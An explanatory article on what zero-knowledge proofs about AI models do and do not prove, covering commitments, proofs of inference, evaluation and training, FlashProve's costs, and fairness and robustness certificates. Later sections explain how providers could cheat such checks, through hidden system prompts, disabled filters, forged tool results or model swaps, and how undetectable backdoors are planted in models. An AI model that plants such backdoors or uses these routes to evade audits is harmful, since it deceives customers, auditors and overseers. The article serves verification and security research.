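# What cryptographic proofs about AI models do and do not establish

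## What is a cryptographic proof about a model?

A cryptographic proof about an AI model is data that lets one party check a claim about a computation another party ran, without repeating the computation and usually without seeing the model. Current AI models are large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on their weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts and companies often keep secret. A typical claim is that a certain reply came from a certain set of weights. Other claims concern a test score or how the developer produced the weights.

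Cryptographic proofs about models are needed because most people use models on someone else's computers. A provider could route a request to a cheaper model, or an intruder could tamper with the text on its way out. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the reply would still read like a competent one. Similarly, an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets.

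Theoretical computer scientists invented proofs of this kind in the 1980s, but for decades nobody could use them for general computations. Thaler (2022) writes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that naive implementations would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. The computation required then fell steeply. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review 27 representative studies from June 2017 to August 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider commits to a model and then proves, for each reply, that this model produced the text.

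### Prover, verifier, statement, witness, relation

The prover, usually the model's developer or host, makes the proof. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. The statement is what the prover publicly asserts, the witness is the secret that makes the statement true, and the relation is the exact rule that connects the public values to the secret. ZKProof (2022), a community effort to standardize the technology, gives the example of a buyer who proves to a seller that she is an adult without revealing her birth date. Her witness is a signed record of that date, and the relation includes the rule that the date must be at least 18 years ago.

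The smallest possible model has a single weight w and computes y = w·x. Suppose the provider's secret weight is w = 3, and a customer sends x = 4 and gets back y = 12. The provider is the prover, the customer is the verifier, 4 and 12 are public, 3 is the witness, and the relation is that w times x equals y. Peng and colleagues write this relation for a full-sized model as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where θ is the secret weights and ŷ is the output. For the one-weight model, this is 3·4 − 12 = 0.

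Most proof systems do not handle ordinary programs directly, so someone must first rewrite the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. The toy model is already such an equation. A neural network needs a great many, and some common operations, such as division, need workarounds that affect the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) reports that rounding to the nearest value instead of toward zero could improve accuracy by up to 11% when training image classifiers and recommender systems inside a proof system. So the proof is about the rewritten model, which may differ slightly from the one the developer intended.

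### Commitments

The toy relation is almost useless as it stands, because it requires only that some number w satisfy 4w = 12. If the provider had returned 20 instead, it could have divided by 4 and used w = 5. The customer needs the weight to be fixed before she asks her question.

A commitment lets a provider fix a model weight w without revealing it. The provider picks a random number r, computes a short value c = Commit(w; r), and publishes c. The provider can later open the commitment by revealing w and r, so that anyone can recompute c. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) states the two properties that such a scheme needs. It must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about w, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different values. Hiding requires the random number. If c were a plain hash of w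 (the output of a fixed function that scrambles its input into a short fingerprint), a customer could hash possible weights such as 1, 2 and 3 and find the one that matches c.

The relation now has two parts, c = Commit(w; r) and y = w·x. The public values are c, 4 and 12, and the witness is the pair (3, r). The provider cannot prove the answer 20, because it would have to open c to 5. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a commercial service, with one public commitment to the weights and a proof with each result. According to Pogorelec, the provider in FlashProve spends about 39 minutes on the commitment, once per model, and the customer downloads 6.5 megabytes.

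### What makes a proof convincing

Cryptographers look for several properties in a proof system. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Knowledge soundness is stronger because it requires that a successful prover hold a witness, not just that one exists. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. In ZKProof's formal definition of zero knowledge, an algorithm without the witness must be able to produce imitations that an attacker cannot tell from real proofs.

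Commitments make knowledge soundness essential. In many schemes, every possible weight has some random number that would open c to it. Some r′ then opens c to 5, although nobody could compute it, so the claim "there is a weight behind c that takes 4 to 20" is true whatever weight the provider committed to. The customer would learn nothing from a proof of that claim. She needs to know that the provider holds a weight that opens c and gives her answer, and binding ensures that the provider can have only one such weight. Thaler makes the same point about passwords: a stored hash may well have a matching password for trivial reasons, so the person logging in has to prove that they know one.

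A zero-knowledge proof does not hide what the public values already reveal. In the toy model, the customer can learn the weight by dividing 12 by 4, both of which are public. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which requires that the proof reveal nothing about the private inputs beyond what the output and the public inputs already contain. For a model with billions of weights, a single reply is not enough to determine the weights.

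How can a short check catch a cheat in a long computation? Mostly by surprise. Leave secrecy aside for a moment and suppose that the verifier knows w = 3. The provider has answered three questions, 4, 5 and 7, with 12, 15 and 21. The verifier picks a random number k and makes one comparison:

12k + 15k² + 21k³ against 3·(4k + 5k² + 7k³)

For k = 2, both sides equal 252. If any answer is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most three, so they agree for at most three values of k. If the verifier draws k at random from the p numbers below a large prime p, wrong answers pass with probability at most 3/p. But if the provider knew in advance that k would be 2, it could answer 10, 16 and 21. The left side would be 20 + 64 + 168 = 252, so the answers would pass even though two of them are wrong.

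Thaler introduces the subject with a close relative of this check, which Freivalds published in 1977. It takes about n² steps to test whether a claimed product of two n×n matrices is correct, while the fastest known multiplication method takes about n^2.37. The saving matters here because most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication.

A verifier who sends a fresh challenge k each time has to take part in every proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes that need by computing k from a hash of the prover's messages, so the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check later. But the prover can then work alone and try one false claim after another until the hash gives a favorable k. The only protection against this is the amount of computation it would take.

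Soundness of this kind is computational. Proofs of false statements may exist, and the system is safe as long as finding one would take, in Thaler's words, "exorbitant computational power." Theorists reserve "proof" for systems that hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and use "argument" for the rest. ZKProof, like nearly everyone in the industry, uses "proof" for both. Designers choose a security level, often 128 bits, which corresponds to an attack of roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. Unlike a theorem of arithmetic, the guarantee depends on the underlying cryptography remaining secure. If someone finds a shortcut through it, proofs of false statements will take little computation to produce, and a verifier will be unable to distinguish them from proofs of true ones.

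Most discussions of cryptographic proofs about AI concern zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). "Succinct" means the proof is short and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Some zkSNARKs also need a trusted setup, in which participants generate public parameters once and must then destroy the secret randomness they used.

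### What the toy proof does not establish

Once the customer has checked and accepted the proof, she knows that the provider holds a weight and a random number that open c, and that this weight times 4 is 12.

She does not know whether 3 is a good weight. The proof would be just as valid if the right multiplier for her purpose were 5. She also does not know how the provider got the 3. It may have trained the model, copied a competitor's, or typed the number in. In their analysis of audits, Luck and colleagues likewise assume that the provider may submit any weights and data it likes.

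The 4 is also open to doubt if it came from somewhere other than the customer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity, the assurance that a given program produced this output from this input, from data integrity, which concerns where the input came from. Even a system that guarantees the source cannot guarantee that the data is true. In the paper's example, cryptography can show that a program fetched its report from a weather website, but not that it was raining in New York.

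The proof covers only one multiplication. The provider may also have computed 7·4 with an undisclosed weight on the same machine at the same time.

A better relation could close some of these gaps. A relation can include any condition computable from the public values and the witness, such as "the provider obtained w by this training procedure." It can include "the weight is good" only once someone defines "good" as a calculation. "Nothing else ran" is harder still to include, because it concerns events outside the computation.

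### Three relations: inference, evaluation, training

Peng and colleagues divide the field into inference, testing and training. Nearly every claim about proofs and models reduces to one or more of these relations. In the table, f_w is the model with weights w, D is the training data, and c_w and c_D are commitments to the weights and the data.

| Relation | Public values | Witness | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
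| Inference | c_w, input x, output y | w and its random number | w opens c_w, and y = f_w(x) |
| Evaluation | c_w, audit set S, threshold t | w and its random number | w opens c_w, and score(f_w, S) ≥ t |
| Training | c_w, c_D, seed, starting weights w₀ | w, D and their random numbers | w opens c_w, D opens c_D, and w = Train(D, seed, w₀) |

The toy proof above is a proof of inference. For an evaluation, suppose an auditor chooses an audit set of three examples, in which 4 should give 12, 5 should give 15, and 7 should give 20. The committed weight gets two of the three right, so the provider can prove a score of at least 60% but not one of at least 90%. Luck and colleagues use a more general version, in which the score threshold can be replaced by any yes-or-no test of the model, its training data and the audit set, including tests of fairness or privacy.

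A proof of training shows that a model's weights result from running a given training procedure on given data. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 1, and the only training example says that 4 should give 12. The procedure is one step of gradient descent, which moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, with a step size of 1/16. The model first answers 4, which is 8 too low, so the proof confirms that the new weight is 1 + (8·4)/16 = 3. If the data had listed 20 as the correct answer, the same step would have given a weight of 5, and the proof would have been equally valid. A real run has many steps, and a random seed can fix the order of the examples. In the scheme by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the trainer commits to the data, takes the order from a public source of randomness, proves the updates batch by batch, and finally publishes a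 commitment to the finished weights.

These proofs support one another only if they share a commitment. A provider could prove a good test score for one set of weights and prove that its replies came from another, and both proofs would be correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore make the trainer hash the weights inside the audit proof, to show that training produced those weights. In the workflow Luck and colleagues describe, the auditor may sign the commitment to the model that passed, and customers then check each reply against that commitment.

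What a proof establishes therefore depends on the relation, not on the name of the proof system. The names are used loosely. In *CS 594*, a university course on cryptography, Block (2026) counts roughly 24 notions of zero-knowledge proof. Allen and colleagues observe that people in the cryptocurrency world often apply "ZK" to proofs that are short but hide nothing. Even a precise name doesn't specify the relation. Two companies could use the same zkSNARK and both advertise "proof of inference," while only one includes the condition that w opens c_w. Without that condition, the other company's customers would wrongly accept 20 as the answer to 4.

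### Signatures, attestation, recomputation and formal verification

Several other techniques also provide some assurance about what a computer did. One is a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a secret key approved a message, but the provider could sign either "12" or "20." The safety organization FAR.AI, on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, quotes a pledge by Anthropic that mentions provably "signing" a model's outputs. Signing is only an analogy for a proof of inference, which ties the reply to a set of weights rather than to whoever has the key.

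With hardware attestation, a chip signs a report about the software it runs. This adds little overhead and works for programs of any size, but it requires trusting the chip and its maker, whereas a proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. Peng and colleagues rate the slowdown as low for trusted hardware and moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. Compared with ordinary serving of the same model, Pogorelec reports a per-GPU overhead for FlashProve of about 72 times across runs and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Someone must also decide which software is acceptable. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, that decision is made at the server that hands out the decryption keys.

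Recomputation is the most direct check: the customer takes the 3 and does the multiplication herself. She needs no cryptography, but she needs the weight, and for a real model she also needs the hardware. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that to let others replay a training run, a developer must release the data, the random seed and the final weights, which most developers refuse to do.

Formal verification is the easiest of these to confuse with a cryptographic proof, because it also produces proofs. A program such as Lean checks a mathematical argument step by step. The result can cover every possible run of a piece of code, whereas a cryptographic proof covers one run that took place. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such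 a proof holds whenever the code runs, but it isn't evidence that a particular server ran it on a given day. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to carry out certain tests before relying on Lean code written by an AI.

FlashProve combines the two. Its developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast verifier in everyday use on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and a person still has to read the Lean statements to check.

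## What does a proof of inference establish about a reply?

A proof of inference establishes that one committed set of weights, run on a stated input under stated rules, gives a stated output. In the toy example, the only rule was a multiplication. For a language model, the rules also cover how to round the weights, how to choose each token and how much text the model can read. Each of these rules narrows what the customer learns.

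FlashProve is the best case to study because its developers published the code and a technical report for a very large model. It is still a prototype, and *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the work as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

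### From the commitment to the customer's check

The provider first encodes the weights and computes a commitment to them in the 39-minute offline step. Pogorelec reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, so the provider rarely has to repeat this step. At FlashProve's best reliable speed, a single GPU would need more than four years to prove that many requests.

The provider runs the model and sends the reply immediately, before the proof is generated. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report, explains that separate hardware recomputes the reply from a complete record and logs the matrix multiplications, rounding and other operations. The proof shows that these steps used the committed weights and followed the rules.

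Rounding shows what that involves. Suppose a step has to divide 53 by 8 and drop the remainder. The standard workaround is for the prover to supply the answer 6 and the remainder 5. The proof then confirms that 53 = 8·6 + 5 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. Without the condition on the remainder, the prover could change the model's output by supplying 5 and 13, because 8·5 + 13 is also 53.

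Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which complicates the proof. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a component called the router picks one of them for each token. One further expert runs every time. The model therefore uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, and FlashProve saves a great deal of computation by proving only the experts that ran. But the proof also has to cover the router's choice, because a provider that could pick experts freely might send a token to the wrong one and get a different reply while still using only committed weights. FlashProve checks the choice without revealing it, though it does not hide the model's architecture.

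The customer runs the verifier on the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. She needs neither a GPU nor the weights. Pogorelec reports that verification takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, only four seconds more than on 24 threads.

### Which tokens the proof covers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses the scores to choose the next one. In Anthropic's main test, according to 孙, each proof covered only the first output token and showed that the committed model scored it highest. In the notation of the earlier table, w opens c_w, and y₁ is the top-scoring token in f_w(x).

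A proof that covers only the first token establishes very little about a reply. If the reply begins with "The", many other models would have begun the same way, and the provider could have taken the rest from any of them. To cover the whole reply, the relation has to repeat the condition at each position, so that y₂ is the top choice after x and y₁, y₃ is the top choice after x, y₁ and y₂, and so on. Anthropic's team also tested this and found no measurable difference in proving time, as expected, since a single pass over the finished text already produces the scores at every position. Proving time is therefore no reason to prove only the first token, and a customer should insist on a proof that covers all of them.

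The choice of test also affects what the headline speed of 110 tokens a second means, because that figure includes prompt tokens. In the main test, FlashProve proved 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds, but the proofs checked only 24 output tokens, or about one every nine seconds. 孙 reports a rate of about 39 reply tokens a second when the proofs covered every token of the replies.

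Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token. Chatbots commonly draw the next token at random instead, with likelier tokens drawn more often. If the top token has a 90% chance at every position, a reply of 100 tokens drawn this way consists entirely of top choices about once in 38,000 tries. An honest provider could therefore almost never prove a randomly drawn reply of that length under the greedy relation.

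A different relation could include the random draw by treating the random numbers as another input. But someone would have to fix those numbers before the provider saw the results. Otherwise the provider could try different sets and prove only the reply it liked best. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because each prompt has only one valid reply.

FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, including both the prompt and the reply. That is roughly 750 English words, too few for most contracts or a long conversation.

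### What a proof costs

The baseline for Anthropic's overhead of 70 to 95 times is vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. 孙 specifies that the lower figure of 72 compares the proofs with the time vLLM took for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole text at once. Writing a long reply token by token takes more GPU time than prefill, so the overhead compared with a complete service would probably be smaller.

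The overhead of proving would still be large. A GPU that proves 110 tokens a second could otherwise read about 8,000. A provider would need dozens of GPUs to prove the work of each GPU that serves customers, unless it proved only a sample of its requests.

A request takes about 58 seconds to prove on its own but about nine seconds as part of a batch of 24, partly because the whole batch shares the work of checking against the weight commitment. Larger batches gain little. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) cites the project's performance guide, which gives 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64 but lists that setting as unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, so FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU a piece at a time.

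All this is much faster than what came before. According to Constantin, only one earlier system had produced a proof for Maverick, and it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. That system was the open-source VerInf, and 孙 gives the details:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Text covered | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
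| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, or 223 seconds for 24 requests |
| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

The times can't be compared directly, because a DGX Spark is a small desktop machine and the two teams set up their tests differently. But the size of a proof doesn't depend on the speed of the machine, and it fell by a factor of about 5,000. The change in checking time may matter most. A VerInf proof took longer to check than to make, so hardly any customer would have checked one.

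Attestable, a startup that launched in August 2026, competes with FlashProve. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the numbers Attestable published at launch. Attestable also used a single H100, and it labels its benchmarks as alpha results. It lists two limits, which it describes as temporary: a 16,000-token window and the conversion of matrix multiplications to whole numbers. The window is about 16 times as long as FlashProve's, enough for a sizable document or a long set of hidden instructions. The conversion leaves Attestable with the same question as FlashProve, whether the model it proves is the one customers normally use.

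Speeds are hard to compare across such systems. noze cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model, on one processor core, but the preprint describes no experimental setup. The number of tokens per second can also differ greatly depending on whether prompt tokens are counted, as FlashProve's own figures show.

### Is the proved model the one in service?

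Providers usually run large models in floating-point arithmetic, with 8 or 16 bits for each weight. Anthropic's team started from a third party's published 4-bit version of Maverick and converted it into a model that uses whole numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so reducing the weights to 4 bits, called quantization, changes nearly all of them slightly.

The team's baseline for ordinary serving was an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick, while the proofs were about the 4-bit whole-number version. These are different functions, so they can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose that one version, asked about a piece of software, scores "safe" at 7.31 and "unsafe" at 7.29. Rounding that shifts each score by a few hundredths can reverse the order. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the two replies may have little in common.

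If a provider serves one version and proves another, some of its honest replies will therefore have no valid proof. It can avoid this by serving the quantized, whole-number version to everyone. The proof then applies to the model in use, but someone has to repeat any safety or quality tests that the developer ran on the original version. The quantized model may well behave almost identically to the original, but a proof of inference doesn't measure whether it does.

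Repeating an inference with a floating-point model often gives different results because of harmless numerical noise, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out. Their method, Token-DiFR, compares the tokens in a reply with the predictions of a trusted reference copy to help distinguish this noise from real problems. A cryptographic proof has no tolerance for such noise unless someone writes it into the relation, for instance by accepting any token whose score is within 0.05 of the best. But every such tolerance gives a dishonest provider some choice over the output. Whole-number arithmetic removes the noise, because adding whole numbers in any order gives the same sum.

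### Who connects the commitment to a name?

Customers want to know whether a reply came from a model they know by name, such as the one in the developer's safety report or on its price list. The proof identifies the model only by a commitment, and the developer decides which name to publish beside it.

FlashProve can expose a model swap only if it happens after the commitment is computed. A lab could write a safety report about an expensive model, then publish a commitment computed from a cheaper one under the expensive model's name. If the lab answered every request with the cheaper model, every proof would be valid.

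With an open model, outsiders can catch this by downloading the weights and computing the commitment themselves, if the provider reveals the random number it used. For Maverick, the files Meta released are not enough, because FlashProve's weights come from a third party's 4-bit version that was then converted to whole numbers. Anyone who wants to tie the commitment to Meta's model has to repeat or trust both steps.

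Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, so the link has to come from another source. An evaluator could require a proof with each reply during its tests and publish the commitment in its report. Customers could then check their own replies against that commitment without trusting the developer's labels, which makes this the strongest use of proofs of inference.

The arrangement depends on everyone seeing the same commitment. A provider that privately gave one commitment to the evaluator and another to its customers could serve each of them a different model with valid proofs. As Сизов notes, labs would have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release. They would also have to publish a new one whenever they changed the weights behind an existing name, and the old report would not cover the new fingerprint.

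### System prompts, filters, tools and routing

Even the right weights are only part of a product. Most chatbots place a customer's question, x, after a system prompt, s, which is a set of instructions from the company that the customer may never see. The model's full input is then s followed by x.

A provider could reveal s, and the proof would work as before. To keep s secret, it might make s part of the witness and prove that *some* text s, followed by x, leads the committed model to the reply y. This proof would be nearly worthless, because the provider could set s to "Repeat the following words exactly," followed by any reply it wanted to give, and a capable model would usually comply. The provider can fix this by committing to s in advance, just as committing to the weight fixed the same weakness in the toy example. Customers then know that everyone gets the same hidden instructions,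 although they still don't know what those instructions are.

Filters are separate programs that inspect a question or a reply and sometimes block or replace it. If a filter replaces the model's answer with a standard refusal, the provider cannot prove that the committed model wrote the refusal, because it did not. The proof looks the same whether a filter lets everything through or the provider has switched it off, so a valid proof is no evidence that a safety filter was running. It would be evidence only if the relation included the filter's calculation and a commitment to its weights or rules.

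When a model uses a tool such as a web search, the results become part of its input. A proof can show that the committed model produced the reply from that input, but not that the text came from the search engine. A provider could insert a forged search result and still produce a valid proof of the reply.

The problem FlashProve handles best is routing, in which a service sends some questions to a cheap model and others to an expensive one. If a customer pays for a particular model and the service secretly uses another, the proof fails. A service that openly chooses between several models can publish a commitment for each, so the customer can tell which one answered. To know that the service followed its stated policy in choosing, the customer would also need a proof about the choice, much as FlashProve needs one for the router inside Maverick.

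### Correct computation, wrong answer

A model can follow its weights exactly and still give a false answer. If the committed model ranks "Sydney" highest as the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that the model's output was "Sydney" but not that it was "Canberra". The relation being proved doesn't include truth, and adding it would be difficult because no one has a formula that determines whether an arbitrary sentence is true.

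This distinction is easy to miss in some of the uses that Anthropic proposes. Sizov quotes the example of a developer who says that a frontier cybersecurity model has checked a software library for vulnerabilities. With a proof, the developer could show that the model received the code and replied that it found no vulnerabilities, but the code may still contain many.

孙 describes a more ambitious version of this idea, a proof of failure. Before releasing a software patch, a provider would prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in it without finding one. At FlashProve's present limit, that would take almost a thousand requests and about two and a half hours of proving on one GPU. Each request could contain at most about 750 words of code and discussion combined, so the model might easily miss a flaw that depends on distant parts of a program. The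 proof would be real evidence, but careless questions would count toward the million tokens as much as good ones, so a reader would also need to check the prompts to judge how much the evidence is worth.

### Replies that carry no proof

A proof covers one request and provides no information about the next, even if the same customer sends it to the same server. A provider can prove every reply to an evaluator and none to anyone else, or prove the easy requests and blame technical trouble for the others. The customer's only defense is to decide in advance to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

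FlashProve makes such a rule harder to apply because it delivers its proofs after the replies. Suppose an intruder takes over a server and inserts a malicious command into code that the model wrote. The provider's separate hardware will be unable to prove the altered text, which will reveal the tampering, but the customer may already have run the code. And if the altered reply carried secrets out of the company, 孙 observes, nobody can retrieve them.

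## Does a proof show that the weights are safe?

A proof does not show that the weights are safe, because nobody has defined "safe" as a calculation that a proof could cover. A valid proof of inference shows only that the model ran correctly, which a model with dangerous weights can also do.

A developer can prove any property that someone can write as a relation, but there is no agreed relation for "safe". The developer can therefore prove only a substitute property, which a model can satisfy without being safe.

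The claim about "any property" is slightly too broad. Many properties that matter for safety concern every input a model might receive, and nobody can run a model on all of them. The developer needs a shorter calculation that proves the property for every input. Suppose the one-weight model must keep its answer below 40 for all inputs from 0 to 10. Since the weight 3 is positive, the largest answer is 3·10 = 30, so one multiplication is enough. Neural networks rarely allow such a shortcut. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that fully deciding whether a network gives the same answer throughout a small neighborhood of an input is NP-hard, so no known method of doing so is fast in every case. Faster methods exist, but they leave some true claims unproved.

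"Safe" lacks a relation for a different reason. The right reply can depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed may want to avoid an accident or to cause one. A developer could have a second neural network grade the replies and include this grader in the relation, but the proof would then show only that the grader rated the replies safe, not that its ratings were correct.

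Substitutes can still be worth proving. Their value depends on how easily an unsafe model can satisfy them.

### Fairness and robustness around one input

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a company, such as a bank, that wants to show a customer that its secret model treated her fairly. The bank proves that the committed model made the decision about her. It also proves that the decision would have been the same if her sensitive features, such as gender, had taken any other value and her remaining features had changed by up to a distance ε.

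Suppose a bank approves a loan when income + 2s is at least 10, where s is 1 for men and 0 for women. The income cutoff is then 10 for women and 8 for men. A woman with an income of 13 gets the loan, and her income is 3 above the women's cutoff and 5 above the men's. Her fairness certificate reports the smaller distance, 3, which is correct because everyone with an income between 10 and 16 gets the loan regardless of gender. The certificate is valid even though the model favors men, since an applicant with an income of 9 gets the loan only if he is a man.

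Yadav and colleagues chose a local measure so that each customer gets a certificate for her own case. A collection of certificates is more informative than one. Across 100 test inputs, models the team had trained to be less fair tended to get smaller values of ε.

FairProof works on small networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and computes a linear formula within each. The bank starts in the customer's region and works outward, always crossing the nearest wall, until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. It then proves that it measured the distances correctly and took the walls in the right order. To save computation, it measures the distance to the whole plane that contains a wall, so the reported ε may be too small but never too large.

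The networks in the tests had two hidden layers with at most ten neurons in total. Proving took 1.17 to 4.90 minutes per customer, plus some preparation in advance. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be infeasible for very large models.

The guarantee also depends on which features are listed as sensitive and how the distance between two people is defined, and no proof can check those choices. If the list includes race but not postcode, a bank can use postcode as a stand-in for race, and the defined distance between two applicants from different neighborhoods may be too large for the certificate to compare them.

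Later systems handle much larger networks. PANDA, by Zhong and colleagues, proves that no small change to an input alters the model's classification. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. The developer searches for good lines outside the proof, so the proof only has to show that they are valid, which takes checks at no more than four points per line. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 2.9 million weights, proving took about four to six minutes and checking the proof took 10 to 14 seconds. These times exclude the zero-knowledge layer, which the team expects to increase them by only a small constant factor. As with FlashProve, the guarantee covers the whole-number version of the model.

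*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairness proof that took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights, using bounds on the fairness of the model as a whole. Llama 4 Maverick has about 8,500 times as many weights.

Testing randomly chosen inputs would take less computation than covering a whole neighborhood of inputs. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) uses this approach for small synthetic networks. Random tests support a claim about most of the neighborhood, but they can miss the one bad input an attacker needs.

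The main obstacle to using such certificates as evidence of safety, more than size, is that robustness and fairness of this kind only concern whether a model treats similar inputs alike. A model can do that and still treat every input badly. For example, a classifier that labels every digit "7" is perfectly robust, since no change to the image alters its answer. Similarly, a lending model that refuses everyone has an unlimited ε under FairProof's definition of fairness.

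### Directional sharpness

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) addresses a broader property called generalization, which is how well a model performs on data it has not seen. Nobody can calculate this exactly because it depends on an unknown distribution of future data, so the paper's method certifies a score that tends to correlate with it.

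The score builds on an observation about training. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures its errors on the training data. In some finished models the loss hardly changes when someone shifts the weights slightly, while in others it rises sharply. Models of the stable kind tend to generalize better. Tan and colleagues put a finished model through a few extra training steps, each on a small random batch of data, and record the sharpness s and the loss L at every step. They then compute

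score = standard deviation of log(s²/L) over the steps

with a tiny constant added inside the logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero. A low score means that the sharpness stayed steady. The provider proves that the score for this model, the committed training data and a public random seed is at most some threshold τ. This proof hides the training data but not the weights, which the verifier already has.

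The evidence for the score is fairly good within its domain. Across 1,152 image classifiers, the score tracked the gap between test loss and training loss more closely than older sharpness measures did. Its rank correlation with that gap, by one common statistic, was about 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the best older measure. The team also trained a model on a set of images in which 1% carried a hidden trigger. This model was as accurate on clean test images as an honestly trained one, but its score was about 16 times as high.

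The proof would take far less time than a proof of training. For VGG-11, an image classifier, Tan and colleagues estimate that it would take 89 minutes, while proving a full training run would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They extrapolated both figures from the published speed of an earlier system.

The certificate requires authentic training data, since a provider could otherwise forge data to manipulate the audit. The verifier must also choose τ, preferably by computing the score for models of known quality on the same kind of task. Tan and colleagues state that the proof confirms the score's value, not its link to generalization. Even if the score tracked generalization perfectly, it would not show that a model is safe, because a model that writes effective malware for systems it has never seen also generalizes well. A correctly proved test score may also be unrepresentative,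 because models can behave differently when the task or setting changes.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that for some models no efficient test can close these gaps. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The model is accurate, but the company can get any application approved by altering a few minor digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

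In the black-box result, the bank can query the model but cannot inspect it. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one, so the bank could try inputs for years without triggering the override. This works for any model and requires only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on the existence of these "one-way functions". Someone who reads the weights cannot find a triggering input either, but they may notice the signature checker.

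The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. The bank gets all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers that the company says it used, and still cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random. The first uses cosines, and its backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same problems being hard. The second uses ReLU units, and its backdoor is undetectable if it is hard to find a faint sparse pattern in random data.

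In the cosine network, each hidden unit computes the cosine of an angle that depends on the input, and the model approves the loan if a weighted sum of the cosines is positive. The company draws the random weights so that adding its secret key to any input shifts every angle by about π, or half a circle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every cosine changes sign. A total of −0.8 becomes about 0.8, and the model approves an application it would have refused. To anyone without the key, the tampered weights look like an ordinary random draw.

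Every kind of proof in the earlier table works for such a model. If x′ is an altered application, the committed weights do produce an approval, so the provider can prove the inference. An audit set of ordinary applications will almost certainly contain no altered ones, so the provider can prove a high test score. The company can also prove the training, because it ran the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data. It tampered only with the random numbers used to set the starting weights, which the relation for training takes as given.

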